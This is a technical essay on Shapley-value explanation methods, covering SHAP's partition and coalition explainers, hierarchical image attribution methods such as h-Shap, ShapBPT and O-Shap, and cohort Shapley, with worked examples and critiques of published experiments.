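The top of the chain divides the credit between feature 4 and a block of the other three features. Whichever side is added second completes the set, so each side gets 1/2. Within the block, the same split gives 1/4 to feature 3 and 1/4 to the pair of features 1 and 2, which get 1/8 each. No partition with a single layer of groups gives the values in the last column.

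The model treats all four features alike, but the last one to join the chain gets four times as much credit as each of the first two. The disparity grows with longer chains. With 12 features, the credits would range from 1/2 to 1/2,048.

Four features have 15 possible trees of this kind. In our model, feature 1 gets 1/2 in three of them, 1/4 in six and 1/8 in six. Eight features have 135,135 possible trees.

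The data don't always settle which tree to use. Suppose the four features have these correlations across all of a lender's records:

| Pair | Correlation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

Every linkage joins features 1 and 2 first. Under single linkage, feature 3 is then 0.20 from that pair and 0.25 from feature 4, so it joins the pair, producing the chain. Under complete linkage, feature 3 is 0.28 from the pair, so it joins feature 4 instead, producing the balanced tree. Switching from single to complete linkage reduces feature 4's credit from 1/2 to 1/4, even though the model, person and correlations stay the same.

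For some models, however, the tree does not affect the attributions. According to SHAP's documentation, the results for linear models equal the ordinary Shapley values. Under the interventional value function, this also holds for any model that is a sum of terms with at most two features each, because the two features in a term split the effect of their interaction equally wherever they sit in the tree. The tree matters only for interactions of three or more features, which may be weak in many models.

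### A quadratic cost, if the tree is balanced

*Exact explainer*, an example notebook in the SHAP documentation, gives the computation required for M features as roughly proportional to 2^M for ordinary Shapley values and to M² for a balanced tree. Rashid and colleagues put it on the order of 4^d for a balanced tree of depth d. This is equivalent to M², because such a tree has M = 2^d features at the bottom.

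At each level, the opposite branch can be hidden or known, so the number of cases in which the software must examine a branch doubles. For a balanced tree with M features, the steps above require 2(M² − 1)/3 + 2 different sets of known features. For 16 features that is 172 sets, compared with 65,536 for ordinary Shapley values. With 100 background records, the model must run about 17,000 times for each explained record instead of 6.5 million.

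A chain requires 2^M situations, as many as ordinary Shapley values, because the number doubles at each of its M − 1 nodes. Single linkage, the default in SHAP's clustering function, tends to produce chains. A user who chose the partition explainer for its speed could therefore end up with a calculation as slow as the full one, along with the chain's lopsided credit.

### Are correlations "accounted for"?

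The developers also claim in SHAP's documentation that the method always gives a group of correlated features the credit it would have received if treated as a group. If the tree puts correlated features together, they consider the correlations "accounted for", in the sense that the group's total credit doesn't depend on what the model does when features in the group contradict each other.

The claim about totals is largely right. The software never separates a branch's features when it computes the branch's total, and Fulop cites Winter's proof that a group's total doesn't depend on how the levels below divide it. In the earlier copied-feature example, a branch that holds x1 and its copy x2 therefore gets a total of 2, however the model splits its weight between them.

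The total for features "treated as a group" still depends on the tree above the group. In the four-feature chain, features 1 and 2 together get 1/4, but they would get 1/3 as a single player alongside features 3 and 4. The method also breaks any correlation between branches. The theorem of Miroshnikov and colleagues, which guarantees that an interventional total matches the conditional one, applies only if the branches are independent.

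The claim doesn't extend to the numbers for individual features, which the charts show. To divide the 2 between x1 and x2, the software takes x1 from the applicant and x2 from background records, and then the reverse. This gives the same interventional values as without a tree: 2 and 0 for the model 2·x1 + x3, and 7 and −5 for the model 7·x1 − 5·x2 + x3.

With a conditional value function, each copy would get 1 in both models. Lee (2022), one of SHAP's two inventors, still defines the method with that value function in her lecture slides. Someone who learned SHAP from that definition and then read that the explainer accounts for correlations could reasonably expect the software to give the same values.

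The tree reduces the number of artificial records. With four features in two pairs, the balanced tree uses 12 of the 16 possible sets of known features. It omits the four that split both pairs but keeps the eight that split one pair, because it needs them to divide credit within a pair. The closest features in a tree are siblings at the bottom, so the software always separates them. Separating them produces an interventional method's least plausible records.

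### Credit left on the branches

The explainer doesn't always reach the bottom of the tree. In an older copy of SHAP's source code (*_partition.py*), the default limit is 500 evaluations per explained record, with one evaluation for each set of known features. A balanced tree with 16 features needs 172 evaluations, which is within the limit, but one with 32 features needs 684. A chain with only nine features also exceeds the limit, because it needs 512.

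The software first explores the branches that change the prediction most. When it reaches the limit, some credit remains on internal nodes, the points in the tree that contain several features. The software divides each node's remaining credit equally among the features below it.

If the explainer had to stop after one split when explaining the model 2·x1 + x3, it would divide the credit of 2 for the branch containing x1 and x2 equally, giving each feature 1. These happen to be the conditional values, but the equal division does not depend on the correlation. If x2 were unrelated to the other features, it would still get 1, although its value would be 0 under both forms.

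For this reason the library doesn't use the partition explainer by default for tables. *SHAP's Partition explainer*, a notebook from an older version of the documentation, says that shared credit works well for text and images, where it makes sense to credit a contiguous chunk of the input, but "can be undesirable" between the features in a cluster of table columns. For tables the developers prefer the exact explainer or, with more features, the permutation explainer, which samples orders of arrival. Both can follow the same tree without leaving credit on internal nodes. All three give the same answer when evaluations are unlimited, so the preference concerns the quality of the approximation. The user still has to choose a tree, and the value function is still interventional.

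Some users may want credit to stay on a branch. Fulop describes doing this by giving a node in the tree a negative distance, which makes the software stop there and split the credit equally among the features below it. This is sensible for one-hot columns or exact copies, where the total is more meaningful than the equal shares. But for income and debts, equal shares would hide which one mattered.

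### Groups that users define

A binary tree is an awkward way to represent what people know about their data. A bank may have five kinds of information about a customer and no reason to join any two before the others. Fulop therefore wrote a second tool, CoalitionExplainer, which accepts any nested set of groups. According to SHAP's *Release notes*, it was new in version 0.48.0 (June 2025), and version 0.49.0 (October 2025) fixed how it builds trees.

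The tool computes Winter values in their general form. If a group has K members, whether features or smaller groups, it evaluates every combination of them, so the amount of computation at that level is proportional to 2^K. Fulop acknowledges that his implementation uses a lot of memory for deep trees and can't stop early, and he considers the older explainer more efficient for the deep trees that clustering produces.

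*SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0** tries the tool on a standard dataset of Californian districts. An XGBoost model predicts the median house price from eight features, and the notebook explains its predictions for 99 districts. One proposed grouping puts rooms, bedrooms, occupancy and house age under "house characteristics". It puts latitude and longitude under "location" and income and population under "neighbours", and joins these two into "area". The notebook reports the following times:

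| Method and tree | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Exact explainer, no groups | 10.06 |
| TreeSHAP, no groups | 0.35 |
| PartitionExplainer, tree built by the masker | 4.85 |
| PartitionExplainer, tree built in advance | 2.14 |
| CoalitionExplainer, no groups | 24.81 |
| CoalitionExplainer, same tree built in advance | 4.98 |
| Two custom groupings | 3.88 and 3.98 |

Without groups, CoalitionExplainer gave the same values as the exact explainer, and with the two-branch tree it gave the same values as PartitionExplainer. These matches show that the new code handles both extremes correctly. CoalitionExplainer took more than twice as long as the older tool in each case, so its advantage is flexibility rather than speed. TreeSHAP, which only works with tree-based models, was much faster than all three.

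The last row doesn't test the new CoalitionExplainer, because the notebook passes both custom groupings to PartitionExplainer. According to SHAP's documentation, PartitionExplainer expects a tree as a matrix, or a function that produces one, but the notebook supplies nested dictionaries. In the older copy of SHAP's source code, the explainer uses only the masker's tree. The timings and charts for the custom groupings may therefore describe the ordinary clustered tree, and the notebook has no check that would reveal this.

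In his thesis, Fulop also explains predictions, based on 67 features, of who will win matches of the computer game League of Legends. For these predictions, the clustered tree produced many small attributions that he found useless as explanations. He suggests instead showing the totals for groups he defined himself, which is close to what Jullum and colleagues do with joint attributions.

### How much the tree matters on real data

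In most published comparisons, the tree appears to change the attributions little. On the Adult census data, the developers found the differences from ordinary Shapley values "not large". They had built that tree from the information the features carry about income, and only relationship and marital status shared more than half of their explanatory power, so there was little redundancy for the tree to account for. In the California notebook, they call the partition values a good estimate of the Shapley values, based on a chart for one district. Fulop reports close agreement for most of 100 districts, also based on charts.

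According to the notebook, the agreement arises because each feature's credit includes what it adds when all the others are hidden and what it adds when all the others are known, and these two amounts bound the result. This can't be the whole explanation, because in the four-feature model the two amounts are 0 and 1, which allows every credit in the table above. A likelier reason is that interactions of three or more features contribute little to these predictions.

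By contrast, *Shapley and Owen values for model output explainability* (2024), from the Spanish bank BBVA's AI Factory, reports a marked difference between Shapley and partition values in the credit given to median income for one district. The team also used the California data, but replaced latitude and longitude with a measure of how closely districts cluster together, and combined two decision trees into one model. The Shapley calculation used 2,520 background records, while the code for the partition values left the masker at its default maximum of 100. Some of the difference may therefore come from the smaller sample rather than the feature tree.

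The team's code also shows how easily an analyst can change the tree without noticing. It builds the tree from 1 − |r| with complete linkage, and a comment describes a one-line call to SHAP's clustering function as equivalent. But that call would use single linkage and treat negatively correlated features as distant, so it could produce a different tree.

Fulop found a more striking effect when he repeated the attack by Slack and colleagues, in which a model hides its bias by behaving differently on artificial records. The biased model based its predictions for defendants in Broward County, Florida, on race alone. KernelExplainer, which uses no tree, largely failed to detect this, while the partition explainer gave race a large credit but also credited some irrelevant features. Those features received less credit when Fulop drew up the hierarchy himself. He got similar results on German credit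 data.

The likely reason is that records made by exchanging whole branches look more like real ones, so the model failed to recognize them as artificial. But the attack was designed for methods without a tree. An attacker who expected the partition explainer could train the model to recognize its records instead, and Fulop warns against assuming that the explainer would resist other attacks.

None of these comparisons changes only the distance or only the linkage, and Fulop leaves studying different distances to future research. With eight features, any tree needs at most 256 evaluations per record, so a lender could easily build trees with several distances and linkages and check whether the main reasons for a rejection stay the same.

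## Hierarchies of image regions

The choice of tree matters more for a photograph than for a table, because explanations of photographs stop far above the individual pixels at the bottom of the tree. An image classifier takes the colours of all the pixels and returns a score for each category, such as "speedboat" or "heron". A common input size is 224 by 224, or 50,176 pixels. Even with a perfectly balanced tree, SHAP's partition explainer would need about 1.7 billion model evaluations to compute a separate attribution for each pixel.

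Pixels are also an extreme case of dependent features. Most have nearly the same colour as their neighbours, so removing any one of them barely changes a classifier's score. Attributions to individual pixels would therefore be tiny and hard to read. Teneggi, Luster and Sulam (2021) note in *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* that pixel-by-pixel maps of large images can look empty because the coloured dots are too small to see. Exact Shapley values are also infeasible to compute. Even for an image of 10 by 10 pixels, they would take tens of trillions of years at one nanosecond per model run.

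A hierarchy of regions eases both problems. The method first divides the credit among a few large regions, then uses its remaining evaluations on the regions that matter. The result is a heatmap over the photograph.

### How to hide part of a picture

A classifier needs a complete image, so the user has to choose what replaces the unknown regions. SHAP can set them to a fixed value (such as a constant colour), blur them, or inpaint them, which means filling them in from the surrounding pixels.

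For images, the choice of how to fill a hidden region replaces the choice between interventional and conditional value functions. Filling it with a constant colour is the interventional form with a blank image as the only background record. How well this hides an object depends on the object's colour, since grey hides a red bus better than a grey elephant. Blurring leaves the region's rough colours visible. Inpainting takes the visible pixels into account, as the conditional form does, but it makes one guess instead of averaging over all the pictures that would fit.

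Suppose a classifier recognizes speedboats only by the water around them. If hidden regions are painted grey, the boat alone scores 0 and the water gets all the credit. A true conditional value function would mostly fill the space around the boat with water, because boats are usually on water, so the boat would get about half of the credit. The boat is like the feature that the model ignores in the copied-feature example. Simple inpainting would probably only smear the boat's colours outwards.

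Separating the boat cleanly from the water doesn't remove the choice, because the two regions still depend on each other. There is also little evidence on how much the fill changes the heatmaps. The SHAP documentation notebook *Explain ResNet50 using the Partition explainer* uses inpainting with 100 evaluations and blurring with 5,000, so its charts don't separate the effect of the fill from that of the number of evaluations.

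### Halving rectangles

SHAP's default tree halves the image across its longer side, then halves each part the same way until it reaches single pixels. As with tables, the pixels of an unfinished region share its credit equally. SHAP's recommended number of evaluations is 300 to 500.

With a limit of 500 evaluations, the explainer can complete at most seven cuts along one branch, which leaves a rectangle of 14 by 28 pixels in our photograph. The first cut takes 2 evaluations and each further cut takes twice as many as the one before, so seven cuts require 254 evaluations and eight require 510. The limit is more restrictive when an object lies across the first cut, because the explainer then needs to explore both halves.

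Suppose an object fills the middle half of a picture, and the model's output is the share of the object's pixels that are visible. The first cut runs through the middle of the object, so each half of the picture gets a credit of 1/2. If the explainer stopped there, every pixel, including those in the background, would get the same credit. A tree whose first cut separated the object from the background would give all the credit to the object after the same two evaluations. With unlimited evaluations, both trees would give identical values, because this model has no interactions.

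### Quadrants, an early method

Teneggi and colleagues' method, h-Shap, is now mainly of historical interest. It divides the image into quadrants and computes a Shapley value for each, which takes 16 model evaluations. It discards the quadrants whose value isn't above a threshold and repeats the process within each of the others, hiding the rest of the image, until the regions reach a minimum size. The remaining regions share the credit equally.

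The method assumes that an image is positive if at least one part of it is, just as a blood smear is infected if at least one cell is. A quadrant with no infected cell then contributes nothing, and neither do its parts, so the method can safely discard it. Finding one infected cell among 1,024 blocks takes five rounds, or 80 evaluations. Teneggi and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, the method gives the exact Shapley values if it continues down to single features. In practice, the assumption fails once the regions are much smaller than the object. A patch of 5 by 5 pixels, for example, is too small for a cell to be recognized, so the map becomes unreliable.

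They replaced hidden regions with the average of the training images, arguing that distant parts of such pictures are roughly independent, so knowing that a cell is present barely helps predict the image many pixels away. This is plausible for a blood smear but not for a photo of a boat on water, where seeing the boat makes water elsewhere in the image more likely.

The tests used artificial images of coloured shapes, where the model had to detect crosses, as well as blood smears with malaria parasites and street scenes with green traffic lights. h-Shap located the targets more accurately than the other Shapley methods, including SHAP's rectangles, and ran 10 to 100 times faster. Its quadrants can still cut through an object, and Teneggi and colleagues suggested fitting the tree to the image as future work.

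### ShapBPT: regions that follow colour

ShapBPT, which Rashid and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, fits the tree to the image. It keeps the partition explainer's formula and replaces the rectangles with a binary partition tree, a structure developed to describe images at several scales.

The construction starts with every pixel as its own region. It then repeatedly merges the two adjacent regions with the smallest distance

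C × A × √P,

where A and P are the area and perimeter of the merged region. C measures how much its colours vary: for each of the three colour channels, take the difference between the highest and lowest value, square it, and add up the squares.

For example, suppose two patches of sky would together form a 20 by 20 pixel square whose values span 10 levels in each channel. Then C is 300 and the distance is about 1.1 million. A patch of feathers and a patch of sky might form a 10 by 10 square whose values span 60 levels in each channel. Then C is 10,800 and the distance is about 6.8 million. The sky patches merge first, although they are larger. The area term keeps the tree balanced, which avoids the long chains that make the calculation slow. Building the tree does not involve the classifier.

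To see which terms in the formula matter, Rashid and colleagues explained 100 photographs with 100 evaluations each. Removing the perimeter lowered the best overlap between the explanation and the object's outline by 3.8%, while removing colour lowered it by 24.4%.

Each split takes two evaluations, so the budgets in the main experiments (100, 500 and 1,000 evaluations) allow 50, 250 and 500 splits. According to the paper's text, the software next splits the region with the most credit, but in the pseudo-code it picks the split with the largest weight in the formula. That would mean working through the tree level by level, regardless of which regions have the most credit.

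Seven experiments compared ShapBPT with SHAP's rectangles, with LIME on a fixed set of image segments, and with five methods that use the network's internal gradients or activations:

| Images | Model | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 574 ImageNet photographs | ResNet50, a convolutional network | Name the object |
| The same 574 photographs | Artificial "ideal" model | Output the visible share of the object |
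| 621 ImageNet photographs | SwinViT, a vision transformer | Name the object |
| 274 MS-COCO photographs | Yolo11s | Detect objects |
| 400 CelebA portraits | Convolutional network | Detect brown hair or eyeglasses |
| 280 MVTec photographs of hazelnuts | VAE-GAN | Find defects |
| 593 ImageNet photographs | ViT-Base16, a vision transformer | Name the object |

(The number of portraits is uncertain, because the appendix gives 106 in one place and 436 in another.)

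The researchers used two kinds of score. The first kind, insertion and deletion scores, measures the area under the curve of the model's output as pixels are revealed or hidden. The insertion score starts with the whole image hidden and reveals the pixels from the most to the least credited, so a high area is good. The deletion score hides the pixels in the same order, so a low area is good. The second kind compares the most credited pixels with a hand-drawn outline of the object. Their overlap is the area they share divided by the area that at least one of them covers. The researchers recorded its average over all cut-offs and its best value.

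Averaged over the seven experiments, ShapBPT ranked above the rectangles and the other methods, and it beat most of its competitors with only 100 evaluations. On the ResNet50 photographs, however, the rectangles had a slightly better insertion score and a worse deletion score, and GradCAM, a method that uses the network's internal activations, reached similar overlaps. The significance tests only reject the hypothesis that all the methods, up to 14 in number, have the same average score, so they don't establish that ShapBPT beats any particular one.

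### Twenty students rank the heatmaps

Rashid and colleagues also asked 20 graduate students to rank explanations of four photographs: a butterfly, a ladybug, a street sign and a bench. The students knew machine learning but were not specialists in explanation methods. For each photograph, they ranked four unlabelled heatmaps from most to least helpful, which gave 80 rankings.

| Method | Ranked first | Average rank |
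|---|---|---|
| ShapBPT | 51% | 1.79 |
| GradCAM | 33% | 2.41 |
| LIME | 10% | 2.56 |
| SHAP's rectangles | 6% | 3.24 |

The preference for ShapBPT over the rectangles is clear (p = 0.00008), but its lead over GradCAM (p = 0.079) and LIME (p = 0.092) is not significant at the usual 5% level. Rashid and colleagues call the study small and preliminary, and plan a larger one.

The students could not know which pixels the classifier had used. They said they liked ShapBPT's maps because they were crisp and had little noise, which is a judgement about presentation. They might have rated a misleading map just as highly if it neatly covered the butterfly.

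### O-Shap: regions that the model scores alike

Another approach lets the model help build the tree. Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026) use it in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, with a method that Zhou and colleagues first presented at a data mining conference in November 2025.

They require a consistent hierarchy, meaning that if the model recognizes a category in a small region, it must also recognize that category in every larger region of the tree that contains it. They call this the positive T-property. For example, if the model recognizes a dog from its face, it must also recognize a dog in every larger region that includes the face.

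Rectangles can break this rule because a larger rectangle may add enough clutter around the face to turn the model's answer negative. Zhou and colleagues make the same criticism of SLIC, a standard algorithm that groups nearby pixels of similar colour, but their formal argument covers only rectangles.

O-Shap first divides the image along its visible edges. It then runs the model on each segment alone, with the rest of the image replaced by a mean value, and merges adjacent segments that get similar scores. Merging continues until the whole image is one region, usually after four or five levels.

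The proof that this tree satisfies the T-property isn't convincing. It assumes that a merged region's score is the average of its parts' scores, which is not how neural networks behave. Each lens of a pair of spectacles might score highly as a monocle, and O-Shap would then merge the two lenses if they touched, but the merged region would look like spectacles rather than a monocle. The proof also requires every merger to join segments with nearly equal scores. But the merging continues until one region is left, so at some point it must join the dog to a background with a very different score.

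On ImageNet photographs with a ResNet50 classifier, Zhou and colleagues report these scores, where higher is better:

| Score | SHAP | h-Shap | O-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game (how far the credit falls on the target) | 0.566 | 0.478 | 0.569 |
| Overlap with the outline | 0.278 | 0.225 | 0.338 |
| Match with a bounding box | 0.615 | 0.494 | 0.471 |
| F1 | 0.402 | 0.411 | 0.417 |
| AUC | 0.559 | 0.573 | 0.587 |

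O-Shap improves most clearly on overlap with the outline. It does worse than both alternatives on bounding boxes, where Zhou and colleagues acknowledge room for improvement, and its lead in the pointing game is negligible.

These figures don't test the paper's main claim, that the segmentation is what matters. Testing it would require comparing O-Shap with the same method using rectangles or SLIC segments, and the paper makes that comparison only through example heatmaps. The "SHAP" column also can't be an exact calculation for separate pixels, since it took under four seconds per image. Zhou and colleagues describe SHAP's running time as exponential in the number of pixels, but their measurements contradict this. When image size increased from 32 by 32 pixels to 256 by 256, SHAP's time rose from 1.64 to 4.19 seconds, while O-Shap's rose from 0.32 to 3.19. O-Shap was faster at both sizes,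 but its time grew more steeply.

They also applied O-Shap to the Adult census data and found that its attributions, unlike SHAP's, were correlated with one another in much the same way as the features were. They count this as a success, which assumes the conditional view of credit. They don't explain how they grouped the census features, which have no visible edges to guide the grouping.

A tree built from the model's scores could in principle pick out regions that the model uses and a person would overlook. But retraining the model can change the tree. If two models get different explanations for the same photograph, they may use the image differently, or the only difference may be how O-Shap grouped it.

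### Scores that favour outlines

The comparison between ShapBPT and the rectangles uses the same model, formula and number of evaluations for both, so it tests the effect of the tree more cleanly than any comparison available for tabular data. It shows that the tree matters a great deal with a few hundred evaluations. It is harder to tell whether ShapBPT's tree explains the model more accurately, because some of the scores favour trees that follow objects.

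Suppose a dog fills a fifth of a photograph, and the classifier uses only its coat, which is a quarter of the dog's area. An exact attribution would credit only the coat, so its best overlap with the dog's outline would be 0.25. An unfinished explanation that had separated the dog from the background, but not the coat from the rest of the dog, would spread the credit evenly over the dog, and its best overlap would be 1. The less accurate map scores higher because overlap measures agreement with a human-drawn outline.

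If the output rises in proportion to the visible part of the coat, the insertion score correctly ranks the exact map (0.975) above the map of the whole dog (0.9). But insertion and deletion both use partly hidden images, which the classifier was not trained on. A network may recognize a complete silhouette on grey more readily than scattered rectangles, whichever pixels led to its original output, and this would favour trees that follow outlines.

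Rashid and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They accept that a model may rely on something other than the outlined object, but reply that this shouldn't bias the comparison, because every method faces the same conditions. The error doesn't affect all methods equally, though, because a tree built from colour boundaries is more likely to produce the outline whether or not the model uses it.

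They also point to the experiment with the ideal model, which they call "fully unbiased". This model responds equally to every pixel of the object and to nothing else, so the object's outline is the right answer. But both trees lead to the same values for such a model, so the experiment can only show which tree reaches them faster. ShapBPT was faster, and the rectangles needed a much larger budget to reach similar scores. This result is useful for models that rely on whole objects, but it isn't evidence about a model that recognizes boats by water.

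The transformer experiments raise the same difficulty. Rashid and colleagues describe the other methods' maps for SwinViT as confused because they assign credit to the background. But if the transformer uses the background, some of that credit is correct. ShapBPT also had the best insertion and deletion scores for this model, which are better evidence for it than its tidy maps.

Teneggi and colleagues had better reason to use outlines in their artificial images, because only a cross made an image positive and the model was right over 99% of the time, which it could hardly have been without using the crosses. They also replaced the network's trained weights with random ones to check that the explanations depended on what the model had learned, and the maps from every method they tested deteriorated badly. Neither the ShapBPT nor the O-Shap paper reports this check. It would be particularly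 informative for ShapBPT, because its regions would still follow the dog's outline if the classifier had learned nothing.

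## Cohort Shapley and a house price prediction in Boston

Filling in unknown features often produces inputs that never occur, such as a customer with features taken from two people or a photograph with grey patches. Cohort Shapley avoids this by using only real records. To find what a model predicts when only some features are known, it averages the predictions for records that resemble the one being explained on those features. Mase and colleagues first described the method in 2019.

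### Similar records instead of artificial ones

For each feature, the user first chooses a rule for whether another record counts as similar to the explained one. For a feature with few values, such as house type, the obvious rule is that the values must be equal. For a numeric feature, two values might count as similar if they differ by at most some threshold δ or a certain percentage, or if they fall in the same range. Mase and colleagues leave the choice of δ to experts on the subject.

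The cohort for a set S of features contains every record that is similar to the explained record on all the features in S. Its members may differ on any other feature. The cohort for the empty set is the whole dataset, and no cohort is ever empty, because the explained record is always similar to itself. The value function is

v(S) = (mean prediction in the cohort for S) − (mean prediction over all records).

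The usual Shapley formula then divides the credit among the features. Suppose a bank's applicants have an average score of 600. The average is 650 among those whose income is similar to that of the applicant being explained, and 655 among those similar in both income and age. If income is added first and age second, income contributes 50 and age contributes 5.

The credits add up to the mean prediction of the cohort for all the features, minus the average prediction. If that cohort contains only the explained record, the sum is that record's prediction minus the average, as in most Shapley methods.

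The method needs a list of records and their predictions, but not the model itself. The models 2·x1 + x3, x1 + x2 + x3 and 7·x1 − 5·x2 + x3 from the earlier example therefore get identical attributions, because they agree on every real applicant. Making a model behave differently on artificial records can't hide its bias, because the method never uses such records. The method is also fairly quick. Explaining all 506 records in the Boston data below took Mase and colleagues 24 minutes on a desktop computer, compared with 2.6 hours for an interventional method with one background record and 5.8 hours for one that used every record as background.

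### An example with one impossible record

*Variable importance without impossible data* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2023) illustrates the method with three yes/no features and the model f = x1 − 2·x2, which ignores x3. The record to be explained is (0, 0, 0). In one dataset, all eight combinations of the features occur once. In the other, (1, 1, 0) never occurs because it is impossible, like a person with no children whose first child is a boy. The cohort means are as follows.

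| Known features | All eight records | Without (1, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| none | −1/2 | −3/7 |
| x1 | −1 | −1 |
| x2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x3 | −1/2 | −1/3 |
| x1, x2 | 0 | 0 |
| x1, x3 | −1 | −1 |
| x2, x3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| all | 0 | 0 |

With all eight records, learning x3 never changes the mean, so its credit is zero. Without the impossible record, learning x3 before the other features raises the mean by 2/21, from −3/7 to −1/3. x3 comes first in a third of the orders and adds nothing in the others, so its credit is 2/63, or about 0.03. The credits for x1 and x2 are about −0.55 and 0.95.

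The unused feature gets credit because the missing record would have had x3 = 0 and a prediction below the average. Without that record, the remaining records with x3 = 0 have a slightly higher mean prediction, so x3 = 0 is weak evidence of a higher prediction. An interventional attribution would give x3 exactly zero.

The same paper has a second model, x1·x2·(1 − x3), which outputs 1 for the impossible record and 0 for every other. When that record is missing from the data, cohort Shapley gives all three features zero, as it should when all the real predictions are the same. An interventional method can recreate the impossible record by taking x3 = 0 from the explained record and the other two features from (1, 1, 1). With the seven real records as background, x3 would get 1/21 and x1 and x2 would get −1/42 each.

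### Subject 205

The Boston housing data cover 506 areas in and around the city, with 13 features and a median house price for each. Mase and colleagues trained an XGBoost model to predict the price and explained its prediction for the 205th area. They chose this area because an interventional method would create some artificial records with feature values far from those of any real area. They did not search for the most extreme case, and they report that many other areas would have had the same problem.

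Two areas counted as similar on a feature if their values differed by less than a tenth of the gap between that feature's 5th and 95th percentiles. The comparison method was baseline Shapley, an interventional method with a single background record, which here held the average of every feature. The model predicted a price of 28.38 (in thousands of dollars) for area 205 and 13.43 for the average record.

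| Feature | Baseline Shapley | Cohort Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| Crime rate | highest credit | among the lowest |
| Average number of rooms | very large | among the top three |
| Share of lower-status residents | very large | among the top three |
| Share of land zoned for large lots | zero | among the top three |

Mase and colleagues suspect that crime's high credit under baseline Shapley comes from an unreliable prediction. Some of the 506 areas have high crime and some have a lot of land zoned for large lots, but none has both. One of the artificial records combines crime and zoning values far from those of any real area, and the model predicts only 14.17 for it, almost as low as for the average record. This makes crime appear to account for most of the difference in price. The explanation is plausible, and in an appendix they attribute a substantial part of the baseline values for this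 area to unrealistic records. But they did not retrain the model to see whether crime's credit would change, which would have been a more direct test.

Baseline Shapley with an average record is also a weak comparison for cohort Shapley. The model predicts 13.43 for the average record, but the mean price in the data is about 22.5, which suggests that the average record is an odd combination of feature values. Baseline Shapley divides a difference of about 15 from that prediction among the features, while cohort Shapley divides a difference of about 6 from the mean prediction. An interventional method that used all 506 areas as background would also start from the mean prediction. When Mase and colleagues used every record as background for a Titanic passenger, unrealistic records contributed much less to the result.

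Crime ranks low under cohort Shapley partly because learning the crime rate removes few areas from the cohort, while learning the number of rooms removes many. This depends on the similarity rule. Crime rates are close to zero in many areas and very high in a few, so a tolerance of a tenth of the gap between the percentiles counts most low-crime areas as similar. A rule based on percentage differences would separate areas with a little crime from areas with almost none, and might give crime more credit.

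Zoning gets credit for a different reason, its correlation with the share of lower-status residents, which the model uses heavily. Areas with many large lots rarely have many such residents, so the mean price rises when the cohort narrows to areas with similar zoning. The model hardly uses zoning itself, if at all, so zoning plays the same role as x2, the unused copy of x1, in the earlier example. The method has removed a doubtful credit for crime, but a homeowner who read its output as a description of the model would wrongly conclude that the model rewards large lots.

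### How often mixing produces unrealistic records

Mase and colleagues also measured how common unrealistic records are. They created artificial records by drawing each feature independently from its values in the data, and called a record realistic if at least one real record was similar to it on every feature. For comparison, they held out 10%, 20% or 30% of the real records and checked how many had a match among the rest. They repeated this 100 times for a range of thresholds. At a threshold of 0.2, twice as wide as the one for area 205, the results were:

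| Data | Features | Independently mixed records | Held-out real records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 13 | about 13% realistic | over 90% realistic |
| Titanic passengers | 6 | 86% realistic | 90–96% realistic |

This test needs the held-out records because, with many features, even a real record may have no match. If the Boston features were independent and spread evenly over their ranges, fewer than one new record in 1,000 would match any of the 506 areas on all 13 features at this threshold. Over 90% of held-out areas have a match, which shows how strongly the real features depend on one another.

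But the 13% figure overstates the problem for most interventional methods. An independently mixed record can take its 13 values from 13 different areas. An interventional value function usually mixes only two areas at a time, which keeps the dependence among features taken from the same area. The share of realistic records should therefore be higher, though the test doesn't show by how much.

For the Titanic, mixing produces few unrealistic records by this measure, so the argument for avoiding artificial records is weaker. Cohort Shapley and baseline Shapley still gave different results for a logistic regression that predicted survival from class, sex, age, fare and two counts of family members on board. For passengers with very high or very low predictions, cohort Shapley gave substantial credit to the fare and baseline Shapley did not, probably because the fare indicates the passenger's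 class.

### What the similarity rule decides

The similarity rule affects both how much there is to explain and which features get the credit. Suppose there are nine flats with areas of roughly 40, 60 or 80 square metres, at distances of roughly 100, 500 or 900 metres from a station. Each combination occurs once, but the measurements are so precise that no two flats have exactly the same area or distance. A model predicts a rent of 10 per square metre and ignores the distance. We want to explain the rent of about 800 for the large flat furthest from the station, where the average rent is 600. If we use the same threshold for both features, as a share of each feature's range, the credits are approximately:

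| Threshold | Flats similar in area | Credit for area | Credit for distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a threshold of zero, the flat is similar only to itself. Whichever feature is added first reduces the cohort to this flat and gets all the credit, and the second adds nothing. Averaged over both orders, the two features get equal credit, even though the model ignores the distance. With d features, each would get 1/d of the difference between the prediction and the average. At a threshold of 1, all nine flats are similar, so the cohort mean never changes and both features get zero credit.

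A threshold of 0.1 gives the sensible answer here because it is larger than the measurement differences but smaller than the gaps between the three sizes, though real data rarely have such clear gaps.

Even a good threshold can fail for an unusual record. If the same flat were five kilometres from the station, no other flat would be similar to it in distance. Learning the distance would then identify the flat and reveal its rent, and at a threshold of 0.1 the area and the distance would again get 100 each. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives a similar example, with three independent, normally distributed features and the record (3, −3, 10). When the conditional averages come from matching records, the third feature gets more credit than the first, even if the model doesn't use the third feature, because a value of 10 is so rare.

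Two copies of a feature get equal credit only if the same rule applies to both. Suppose the data for the nine flats contained the area twice and omitted the distance, with a threshold of 0.1 for one copy and 0.6 for the other. The first copy would get 150 and the second 50.

This dependence makes it easy to hide a feature. Suppose all of a lender's applicants are under 65. If the lender counted everyone under 65 as similar in age, age would get no credit for a 30-year-old's prediction, even though the model, its predictions and the records were unchanged. Widening a threshold has much the same effect as merging categories before an audit, but it is easier to notice if the lender has to publish its similarity rule.

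### Sundararajan and Najmi's objection

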